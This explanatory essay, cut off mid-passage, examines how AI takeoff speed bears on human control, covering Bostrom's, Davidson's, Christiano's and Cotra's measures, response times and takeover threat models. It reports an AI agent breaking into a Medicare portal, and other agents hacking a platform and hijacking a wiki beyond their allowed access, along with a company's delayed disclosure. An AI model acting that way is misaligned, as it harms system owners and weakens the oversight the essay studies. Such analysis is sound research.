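# AI takeoff speed and human control: how the choice of prior changes the estimate

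## What takeoff speed means and why human control may depend on it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens.

Interest in takeoff speed comes mostly from the claim that a faster takeoff leaves people less time to correct mistakes. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in days, people cannot react, because the systems will change again before anyone understands the first fault. If the same change takes decades, people can correct mistakes as they arise. Keeping control here means that people can still notice, stop and change what advanced AI does, and so affect how things turn out.

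The worry that people may not have time to control a machine is older than the word "takeoff", and it did not at first depend on machines being smarter than people. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that slow human reactions could cancel human control over a fast machine, just as a driver may hit the wall before managing to brake. He had in mind the checkers programs of the day, which could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Human action works by feedback, he explained, so the power to intervene is useful only if people learn what is going wrong while there is still time. When a machine handles its data faster than people can match, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner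 goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Five years later the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason why the gap in ability might widen by itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, he wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought human survival depended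 on building the machine early. But he does not say in the passage how long each round of redesign would take, and takeoff speed depends on that.

### Bostrom's three classes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. He sorted the possible answers into three classes, which Grace (2014) summarizes in *Superintelligence 6*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

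Bostrom chose these categories because they differ in how much people could do during the takeoff. A slow takeoff gives humanity time to adapt and respond while it is happening. A moderate takeoff leaves some time to respond, but much less for trial and error. In a fast takeoff, he writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" (quoted in a blog's chapter summary, *Superintelligence*, 2020). The outcome then depends entirely on preparations people made beforehand.

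Other writers use the same words for different durations. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses only two categories, a "hard" takeoff of minutes, hours or days and a "soft" one of many months or years. A takeoff of nine months is therefore moderate for Bostrom, fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and soft for Sarma. Giving a duration is less ambiguous than using a label, although the duration still depends on which events mark the start and end of takeoff.

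Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. He reasoned from a small equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success attracts money and talent. Later the system would pass a point he called crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. He also expected recalcitrance to fall, or at least not to rise much, since a human-level system could be given more hardware or could read what civilization has already written. Because the rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, these changes would make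 growth accelerate.

Grace reconstructed the argument step by step and did not think it held. She found the step from "much effort is going in" to "crossover is near" the most open to dispute. Suppose, she wrote, that Google makes its search engine 10% faster. Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A project has to supply a large share of its own inputs before this feedback speeds it up much, and Grace saw little in the chapter to show that an AI project would reach that share quickly. She also looked at renewable energy, where public funding jumped around 1980, and found surprisingly little sign of the jump in measures of technical progress.

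Brundage (2015), *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, describes two more objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI research might be stalled by exponentially growing complexity. Both objections concern how likely a fast takeoff is, but they don't address Bostrom's reason for fearing one.

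### What people could do with more time

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the fullest account of the benefits of a longer takeoff. Safety researchers today do not know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work will turn out to be useless. During a slow takeoff they could study something close to the real thing, which might make their work several times more valuable. More people would also become concerned. If the public came to see the problem as imminent, support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total effort might grow by a factor of hundreds. Researchers could also do more of the work in sequence, with each result building on the one before.

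A slow takeoff appeals to institutions largely because they need to take steps in sequence. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company wanted to deploy weaker systems first and learn from them, to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for roughly human-level AI.) That plan depends on having time between the weaker systems and the dangerous ones. If that time shrinks, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, governments and other bodies would have to make decisions far faster than they were designed to, with no room for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

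Sarma, by contrast, argues that a hard takeoff should disrupt society less than a soft one if the AI's designers have given it the right goals. He uses "takeoff speed" to mean the rate at which the AI's intelligence changes, which may differ from the rate at which the world visibly changes. A more intelligent system acts with more information and skill, so a faster takeoff shortens the clumsy intermediate stage. This conclusion follows if the goals are right, but that assumption excludes the case in which people need time, when the designers got something wrong. Sarma himself says that a soft takeoff may leave opportunities to intervene when early systems have design flaws.

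A harder problem is that people may waste the time a slow takeoff gives them. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that alarm might lead people to halt a project that visibly threatens a sudden takeoff, if the argument against it is clear enough. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without reassessing the danger. Experience with early systems also helps only to the extent that the dangers of a vastly superhuman AI resemble those of an AI with, say, twice human ability. Another post, *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, describes a smooth transition in which AI is at first more or less under control and something like property rights is in force. It still predicts that ordinary humans will die out within decades, because they are too slow to take part in the economy that the AIs run.

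These are guesses about worlds nobody has seen, and the second author disclaims strong confidence, but they do qualify the opening claim. Wiener's driver needs time to brake, but must also be watching the road. A long takeoff makes control possible without guaranteeing it, while a takeoff of hours or days removes the chance of correction unless people have prepared in advance.

### Speed, timelines and continuity

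People often confuse takeoff speed with two other quantities. The first is timelines, or when takeoff starts. Human-level AI could arrive next year and then take thirty years to become superintelligent, or arrive in 2090 and take a week. The two are easy to confuse because "fast" can be taken to mean "soon" in everyday speech.

OpenAI's statement puts timelines and takeoff speed on the two axes of a two-by-two table, and reports that many at the company think the safest box is short timelines with a slow takeoff. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes that, in principle, a late start with an equally slow takeoff would give people the same time during takeoff and more time before it. The case for an early start is that it makes a slow takeoff more likely. If AI arrives late, the world may have accumulated a large stock of computing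 hardware, a "compute overhang", which new software could exploit all at once. Timelines and takeoff speed may therefore be correlated, but a forecast of one does not supply the other.

A takeoff is discontinuous if it includes a sudden leap well above the earlier trend. A continuous takeoff has no such leap but can still be very steep. Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Even assuming no jumps, he gave about a 15% chance that this would take less than a year and about a 60% chance that it would take less than five. He reasoned that going from 20% to 100% might not be much harder than the earlier steps, since human brains have only about three times as many synapses as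 chimpanzee brains, and that AI would by then be improving quickly, with more funding and with AI doing part of the research. Seeing no jumps so far is therefore weak evidence that people will have plenty of time. Conversely, an abrupt breakthrough could begin a takeoff that then takes decades.

### Cotra's "one parameter"

For years, the debate about AI risk was largely about timelines. In February 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that this had changed. Cotra (2026) observed that even people who doubt the danger now often expect AGI within five or ten years, and some think it is already here. Yet they and those who worry about it disagree as sharply as ever about how imminent the risk is and what policy should do about it. Cotra explains this by saying that the two camps agree on when AGI will arrive but disagree on how much will happen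 afterward.

To make the disagreement concrete, Cotra asks about physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that improves AI leads within months to something unfathomably superhuman, which needs only months, weeks or even days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also exists, but it has to run through factories and chip plants, so the world takes years to become unrecognizable. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science will speed research up modestly or merely stop it from stagnating.

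Takeoff speed also affects how much power a lead in AI gives a country and how valuable it is to slow down. A country with a six-month lead in AI can probably impose its will on the rest if that becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, but probably not if it becomes a lead of only six months. On the faster views, a delay might give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200. People who expect no takeoff see less value in a delay because they think there will be little to absorb.

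Cotra is inferring what sceptics believe, and offers no survey of them. Takeoff speed also can't explain every disagreement, since the author who expects ruin after a smooth takeoff disagrees with optimists who expect the same takeoff. But Cotra's argument does explain how two people can give the same date for AGI and opposite advice. She also warns that people with the very shortest timelines often mean something milder by "AGI", which makes the takeoff that follows look longer.

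### Priors and logarithmic scales

If keeping human control depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts, anyone estimating the chance of keeping it has to assign probabilities to different takeoff durations. The usual starting point is a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible durations, set before considering the specific evidence.

A customer finds a shop locked, with a note on the door reading "Back soon". The customer knows nothing about the owner and assumes only that the wait will be between 1 minute and 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours). The customer's prior is how likely they think different waits in that range are. If they then saw a steaming cup of coffee on the counter, they would use that evidence to revise the prior.

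There are two natural ways to draw the range. On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal numbers of minutes. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the stretch from 1 to 10 minutes is as long as the stretch from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold step is one order of magnitude. Two customers who both say they have no idea when the owner is coming back can give very different odds, depending on which scale they use. A customer who spreads belief evenly along the linear scale gives a 90% chance to a wait of more than 100 minutes and less than 1% to a wait under 10. One who spreads it evenly along the logarithmic scale gives each of those outcomes a one in three chance.

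The same difficulty is far larger for takeoff. Bostrom's classes of takeoff run from minutes to centuries. If the range is one minute to two centuries, the longest takeoff lasts about 100 million times as long as the shortest. A uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over duration, gives a takeoff of a week or less about one chance in ten thousand. A log-uniform prior, which gives every tenfold increase in duration the same probability, gives it about one chance in two. Someone who claims to know nothing about takeoff speed could therefore be nearly certain that people will have more than a week to react, or could think the chance is about even, depending only on whether they spread probability evenly over duration or over its logarithm.

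## Deciding what to time: start point, end point and clock

A prior over takeoff durations, like any claim that takeoff will last three years, depends on a choice of start point, end point and clock. A different choice can change the estimate several-fold, even if beliefs about AI stay the same.

Davidson's 2023 forecasts show that a single view of the future can give very different takeoff lengths, depending on what is timed. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His full report for Open Philanthropy gives a median of five years for the same span when only the tasks in AI research are counted. He expected less than one year between human-level AI and superintelligence. He thought people would need about ten years to go from using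 AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in nearly all of them.

### Human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom measured takeoff in calendar time, from human-level AI to superintelligence. Both endpoints are vague, and Cotra calls the terms "very slippery" in *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She adds that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming the feats it could achieve.

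Davidson did not make this his main measure, for different reasons. He thought people disagreed more about the period before human-level AI, when systems are worse than people overall but already have a huge impact. He also thought that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity if it tried. If so, Bostrom's measure starts after much of the time for correcting mistakes has passed.

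### Christiano's output-doubling test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend), proposed calling takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise, any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

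The test gives a yes or no instead of a duration, though a "slow" result implies at least four years of unmistakable growth. The result can also be compared with history. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

Steady progress in AI can still fail the test. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, that human output stays at 1, and that AI output, *a*, multiplies by *g* every year. Total output first doubles within a year when

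1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), so *a* = 1/(*g* − 2)

If AI output triples each year, the one-year doubling of total output begins when AI already produces as much as people do. Over the preceding four years, total output has risen from about 1 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output brings the increase to slightly more than a doubling, so takeoff narrowly counts as slow. The forum exchange *a slow takeoff might still look fast* discusses this case. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. Total output has barely grown before then, so takeoff is fast.

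One participant in the exchange raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff on this test from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all the probability on cases close to the boundary. The participant also thought it fairly likely that some measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how much value each gives to AI research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a more basic objection in a written discussion with Christiano (2021). He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year and then everyone to die within seconds. In his view, regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from showing up in output, and a system able to get around those barriers would no longer need the economy, so output would give no warning. Under Christiano's test, this would count as a fast takeoff only if an AI consuming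 the solar system in a few days counts as a doubling of output.

### Davidson's measure: from 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson also considered timing takeoff by economic growth, for instance from the year world output grows by 5% to the year it grows by 30%. He preferred to measure what AI could do, because AI abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks held output back.

His clock starts when AI could "readily" automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and stops when it could do the same for all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A task counts as readily automated if organisations would find the necessary changes to their software and workflow profitable, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone now doing the task. Cognitive tasks include any work the brain does or that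 someone could do remotely, so part of a plumber's job counts.

Davidson admits that starting when AI could do 20% of tasks is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach it, and 50% too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. At 20%, AI could do work worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and half of that pays for labour. The share of tasks AI could do is also hard to observe, and the economy keeps creating new tasks.

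Davidson estimated the duration by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software) developers need to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, though he found anything from one to eight plausible. If human investment alone raised effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, covering that distance would take eight years. A fuller simulation, in which AI does a growing share of the research, gave five years. Running it many times with different inputs gave a median of about three years.

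Davidson then adjusted the results by judgment. The table gives the probabilities he held in 2023, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. He called them "not robust".

| What Davidson timed, and the training requirement he assumed | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy, 10³⁶ operations | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research, 10³⁶ operations | 10% | 30% | 70% |
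| Tasks in the whole economy, 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The first two rows reflect the same view of the future, Davidson's, and differ only in their start and end points. He expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, and progress would be fast. Timing the automation of AI research instead starts the measurement earlier and includes some of the slower progress before that point, which lowers the chance of a takeoff under one year from 25% to 10%.

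The third row reflects a different belief about the world. The training requirement is the number of arithmetic operations needed, with 2020 algorithms, to train AI that can do every cognitive task. If that number is 100,000 times smaller, the gap between the weaker and the stronger AI is likely to be smaller too. Developers would also reach the start of the gap while their largest training run still used a small fraction of the world's AI chips, so they could cross much of it by using more chips.

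These inputs are now out of date. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, points out in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. With his original settings, his model predicted that AI would become able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040, but its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s when the data is updated.

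### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project breaks takeoff into stages, and concentrates on the work that makes AI better. Its December 2025 model uses these milestones, among others:

- An automated coder can do all the coding at a company building advanced AI, and so replace its entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of AI research and development, which makes the human researchers obsolete.
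- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.
- A superintelligence is above the best humans by twice as much as they are above the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task.

With milestones like these, a forecaster can say which part of takeoff is fast. If the step from coder to researcher takes three years and the step from researcher to superintelligence takes three months, someone who starts the clock at the coder will report a takeoff of more than three years, while someone who starts it at the researcher will report three months.

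The definitions have also changed, so forecasts of the time "from coder to superintelligence" made in 2025 and 2026 start at different events. In April 2025, the coding milestone in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) was a "superhuman coder". The company had to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. By August 2026, the milestone in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was an "automated coder", and the test was whether the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using the AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the superhuman AI researcher by a similar choice and expect it in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down.

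### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff (how quickly AI's abilities grow) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects on the world grow). His own measure and the AI Futures milestones concern capability, while Christiano's test concerns impact.

Cotra also measures impact, but on technology instead of output. The measure is the number of years' worth of progress in physical technology that the world makes in each calendar year, where one year's worth is the average annual progress of human scientists and engineers over the past 20 years or so. To turn this rate into a duration, one also has to choose a total amount of progress. For example, a century's worth takes ten years at a rate of ten and one year at a rate of a hundred. On the fast view that Cotra describes, physical technology hardly speeds up while AI is improving its own software, then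 accelerates sharply, so a clock based on capability would record most of the takeoff before Cotra's measure rose much.

The gap between the two kinds of takeoff depends on whether the AI does what people want. If it does, Davidson weakly expected impact to lag behind capability. New technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth, workers whose jobs are at risk will try to block AI, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls a similar delay the "diffusion gap". He defines it as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten.

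The lag could also end suddenly if companies kept their best AI for their own research until it was superhuman and then released it all at once. If the AI does not share human goals, Davidson expected impact to grow faster than capability, because human caution would limit what AI did only until AI systems realised they could overpower people. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while it was still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, so impact is a poor warning signal for that danger.

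### Calendar time and useful work

All these measures use calendar time, but people can get more done in some months than in others. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post from a 2019 MIRI summer programme, describes a world in which human-level AI consists of simulated people who keep their human values. Because they think faster than ordinary people, humanity could stay in control even if superintelligence followed within days. In a more ordinary example, automated programming might make every computer scientist 100 times as effective. The post therefore proposes to measure takeoff by how much work humanity can do on alignment between human-level AI and superintelligence. A crude version would count the AI safety papers published in that time.

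A commenter replied that the measure is hard to use because nobody knows how much alignment work is needed or how much people could do in a crisis, so it is sensible to want more calendar time. The example of the simulated people also assumes that they are trustworthy, when people would still be trying to find out whether they could trust their AI. Faster research also does not speed everything up equally. If trusted AI did safety research at 100 times the human pace, six months would contain 50 years of research but only six months of court hearings and elections.

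The post is right that a short takeoff leaves more room for correction when people have trustworthy help. But we can account for that help by reducing our estimate of the time people need to respond, and still measure takeoff duration in calendar time, which is easier to forecast and check.

### When to stop the clock

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI, lists six possible end points in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). They range from the development of a system with particular abilities to the death of every human. One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice.

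Daniel Kokotajlo had argued for this end point in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, with three examples in which people lose their influence before AI takes power. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger are about to build and release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems throughout the economy are so profitable that politicians will not slow them down, even as their abilities outpace safety research. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In the second and third examples, people could lose control before human-level AI exists, and so before Bostrom's clock starts.

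Christiano also expects the loss of control to come before takeoff ends. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that if a rapid intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence, people will quite likely lose control of their AI systems during the explosion.

For a question about control, the clock should stop when people can no longer change the outcome. If superintelligence is five years away but people will lose that ability after three, the takeoff duration to use is three years. The clock should start early enough to include the time in which people can still change the outcome, which favours starting at Davidson's 20% mark or an automated coder rather than at human-level AI. The end point is hard to observe, and Kokotajlo says that people may lose influence gradually over several years, so a forecaster may need a capability milestone as a stand-in. Davidson expected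 AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, so on his scale the stand-in would fall somewhat short of 100%.

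## Estimating how much time people need to keep control

A one-year takeoff is short if people need two years to correct a serious mistake, and long if they need a month. A forecaster therefore needs a second duration to set beside the length of the takeoff. This is the response time, written τ, which is the time people need to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act:

τ = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

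People often start to act before they fully understand a problem, so the steps can overlap, which makes their sum an upper limit. Nobody can measure τ for a superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from cases where weaker AI did something its developers did not intend and people had to respond.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency, got in without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

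*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), by the journalist Tom Williams, reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The last two dates below come from *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
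| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally, after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm that the security flaw exists | 88 |
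| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI and officials hold a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

Noticing the breach took 84 of the 97 days. OpenAI needed 54 days to find it in its own records and 29 more to send an email, which went unread for almost 36 hours. Understanding it took another 11 days. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said officials were unsure what the agent had done until the technical briefing. By the time of the public announcement two days later, officials had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better.

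People could have avoided much of this delay. OpenAI took about a week to notice that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach that quickly and called the right official the same day, the whole response might have taken about three weeks.

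When a company notices a problem quickly but doesn't disclose it, people outside the company don't benefit. OpenAI also failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters first reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*. Unnamed employees said they had known about the hijacking for weeks.

The time needed to understand AI incidents may be harder to cut, because they are new. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that Australia's procedures for malicious attacks were good and well tested, but not designed for novel incidents like this one. Nobody was sure how novel the breach was, so the government did not consider its wider implications early.

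This was also a mild case, involving one website and no personal records. The government spent longer on a larger but more familiar incident, the 2024 theft of data on about 12.9 million Australians from MediSecure, a health company. It formally coordinated the response from 15 May to 30 September, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*.

### Laws, treaties and research

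Closing a portal deals with one fault, but changing how companies build AI and report accidents requires a different kind of response, which takes much longer.

Within about a week of the public announcement, Australia ordered its departments to urgently review outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). On 10 November, 144 days after the breach, ministers announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could fine companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. So even with a clear incident, public anger and a government in favour, Australia will pass a law more than six months after the breach, and companies will then need time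 to comply.

International agreement is slower still. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. People often cite the Montreal Protocol, which limits these chemicals, as a model of successful cooperation. Governments signed it in 1987, 13 years after the warning, and it came into force in 1989.

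Safety research can take years to settle even a basic question. In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, described a disagreement he had with Dario Amodei in 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers made it larger, and Irving doubted it. More than seven years later, Irving still distrusts that kind of generalisation and says nobody has a strong argument that AI companies' current methods will work on superintelligence.

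The value of τ therefore depends on the case. Reasonable estimates are three weeks to three months for a contained fault, a year or more for a law, and a decade or more for a treaty.

### How speed costs control

Dividing the takeoff duration T by the response time gives roughly the number of times people can find a mistake, fix it and see whether the fix worked. If each round takes three months, about as long as the Medicare response, a three-year takeoff allows twelve rounds, a one-year takeoff allows four and a one-month takeoff allows none. If each round needs a new law and a law takes a year, the same takeoffs allow three, one and none.

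People can complete a round of correction only if they survive the failure that starts it. Irving contrasts capabilities work, where developers notice when an experiment produces a weak model and try again, with alignment work, where a serious enough failure may be irreversible. A round is therefore useful only if it happens while AI is still too weak to prevent the correction.

A short takeoff also leaves researchers little time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. All current evidence about alignment comes from models that are below human level in important respects, and Irving expects a "phase shift" when models pass that level. He gives a small example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they also trained it to write poetry, it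 readily wrote racist poems, because the earlier training had not carried over to the new task. Researchers could adjust a chatbot's data and try again, but if takeoff lasts weeks, the company may have replaced the system before anyone finds this kind of failure.

Speed can also turn a small lead into decisive power, as Cotra argued about rival countries. If AI produces 20 years' worth of technological progress in each calendar year, a group with a six-month lead has technology ten years ahead of its rivals'. Forethought lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. In both cases, nearly everyone else loses the power to stop or change what the AI does. The prospect of such a lead also gives competitors a reason to skip checks, so people may have less time to decide than they would expect from the calendar alone.

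The last mechanism is human review. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Cotra said that if people have to manage, approve and review the work, "then things can only go so fast". An extremely fast takeoff, such as one lasting days, is possible only if people have already handed most of the reviewing, as well as most of the work, to AI systems, and an AI reviewer may have the same faults as the AI it reviews. Cotra would like companies to publish the share of changes to their internal code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, since a rising share would give outsiders some warning.

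### The argument from speed

Katja Grace, whose objections to Bostrom appeared earlier, set out the general case with two colleagues in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It has four premises:

1. Advancing AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
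3. Events could move so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people stop taking part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

The first premise already holds in some areas. Australia's Department of Home Affairs has told other agencies that advanced AI is cutting the time a cyberattack takes from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. It is less clear that the same will happen in medicine or manufacturing, and AI Impacts notes that AI may not speed up progress much more than other kinds of technology have.

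The Medicare case supports the second premise, but AI Impacts objects that AI will also help people detect and respond to risks faster. AI could have sorted the Services Australia inbox in seconds, and might have found the break-in among OpenAI's records much sooner. It could have done less to shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, because the company already had the information. Faster analysis also does not make a parliament vote sooner. AI will probably shorten some steps much more than others, and the slow human steps will then make up most of τ.

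The third premise is only that events could become that fast. Whether they would become that fast depends on how quickly an AI could gain dangerous abilities and what obstacles people had put in its way, which the six conditions below address.

People who accept the first three premises can still reject the fourth. AI Impacts say that deliberate steering may never have played much part in the survival of civilisation. If people have come this far mostly by luck and local adjustment, they would lose less by giving it up. But markets, armies and governments have so far depended on people. Irving points out that once machines can produce and consume everything themselves, people may no longer matter to the economy, and market forces would not guarantee them a good future. The fourth premise is still false if the AI that makes the choices reliably makes them for people's benefit.

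AI Impacts adds that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity, and that the same reasoning would justify worry about many technologies that turned out to be manageable. These are good reasons not to infer extinction from rapid change, but they don't apply to the second premise, which is the only one needed to connect takeoff duration with control.

### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

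Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, split the idea of a fast catastrophe into six conditions:

1. Someone creates a superintelligent agent.
2. The agent either has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something that can do catastrophic harm.
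5. The knowledge and the control together make it capable of causing the catastrophe.
6. It misuses this capability quickly.

"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means over months to years. If the agent has the knowledge at the start, the third condition is unnecessary. Luuk argues that the six conditions together are enough for a fast catastrophe, so people who disagree about whether one could happen can look for the condition they dispute. Multiplying six guesses together as if the conditions were independent would be a mistake, because an agent intelligent enough to meet the first condition is also more likely to meet the third and fourth.

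Luuk doubts the third condition most when the agent would have to invent physical technology. Intelligence helps in choosing which experiment to run, but the experiment still takes as long as it takes. In Luuk's simulation, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of all the hypotheses are useful, then

chance of a useful pick = β + (1 − β)*r*

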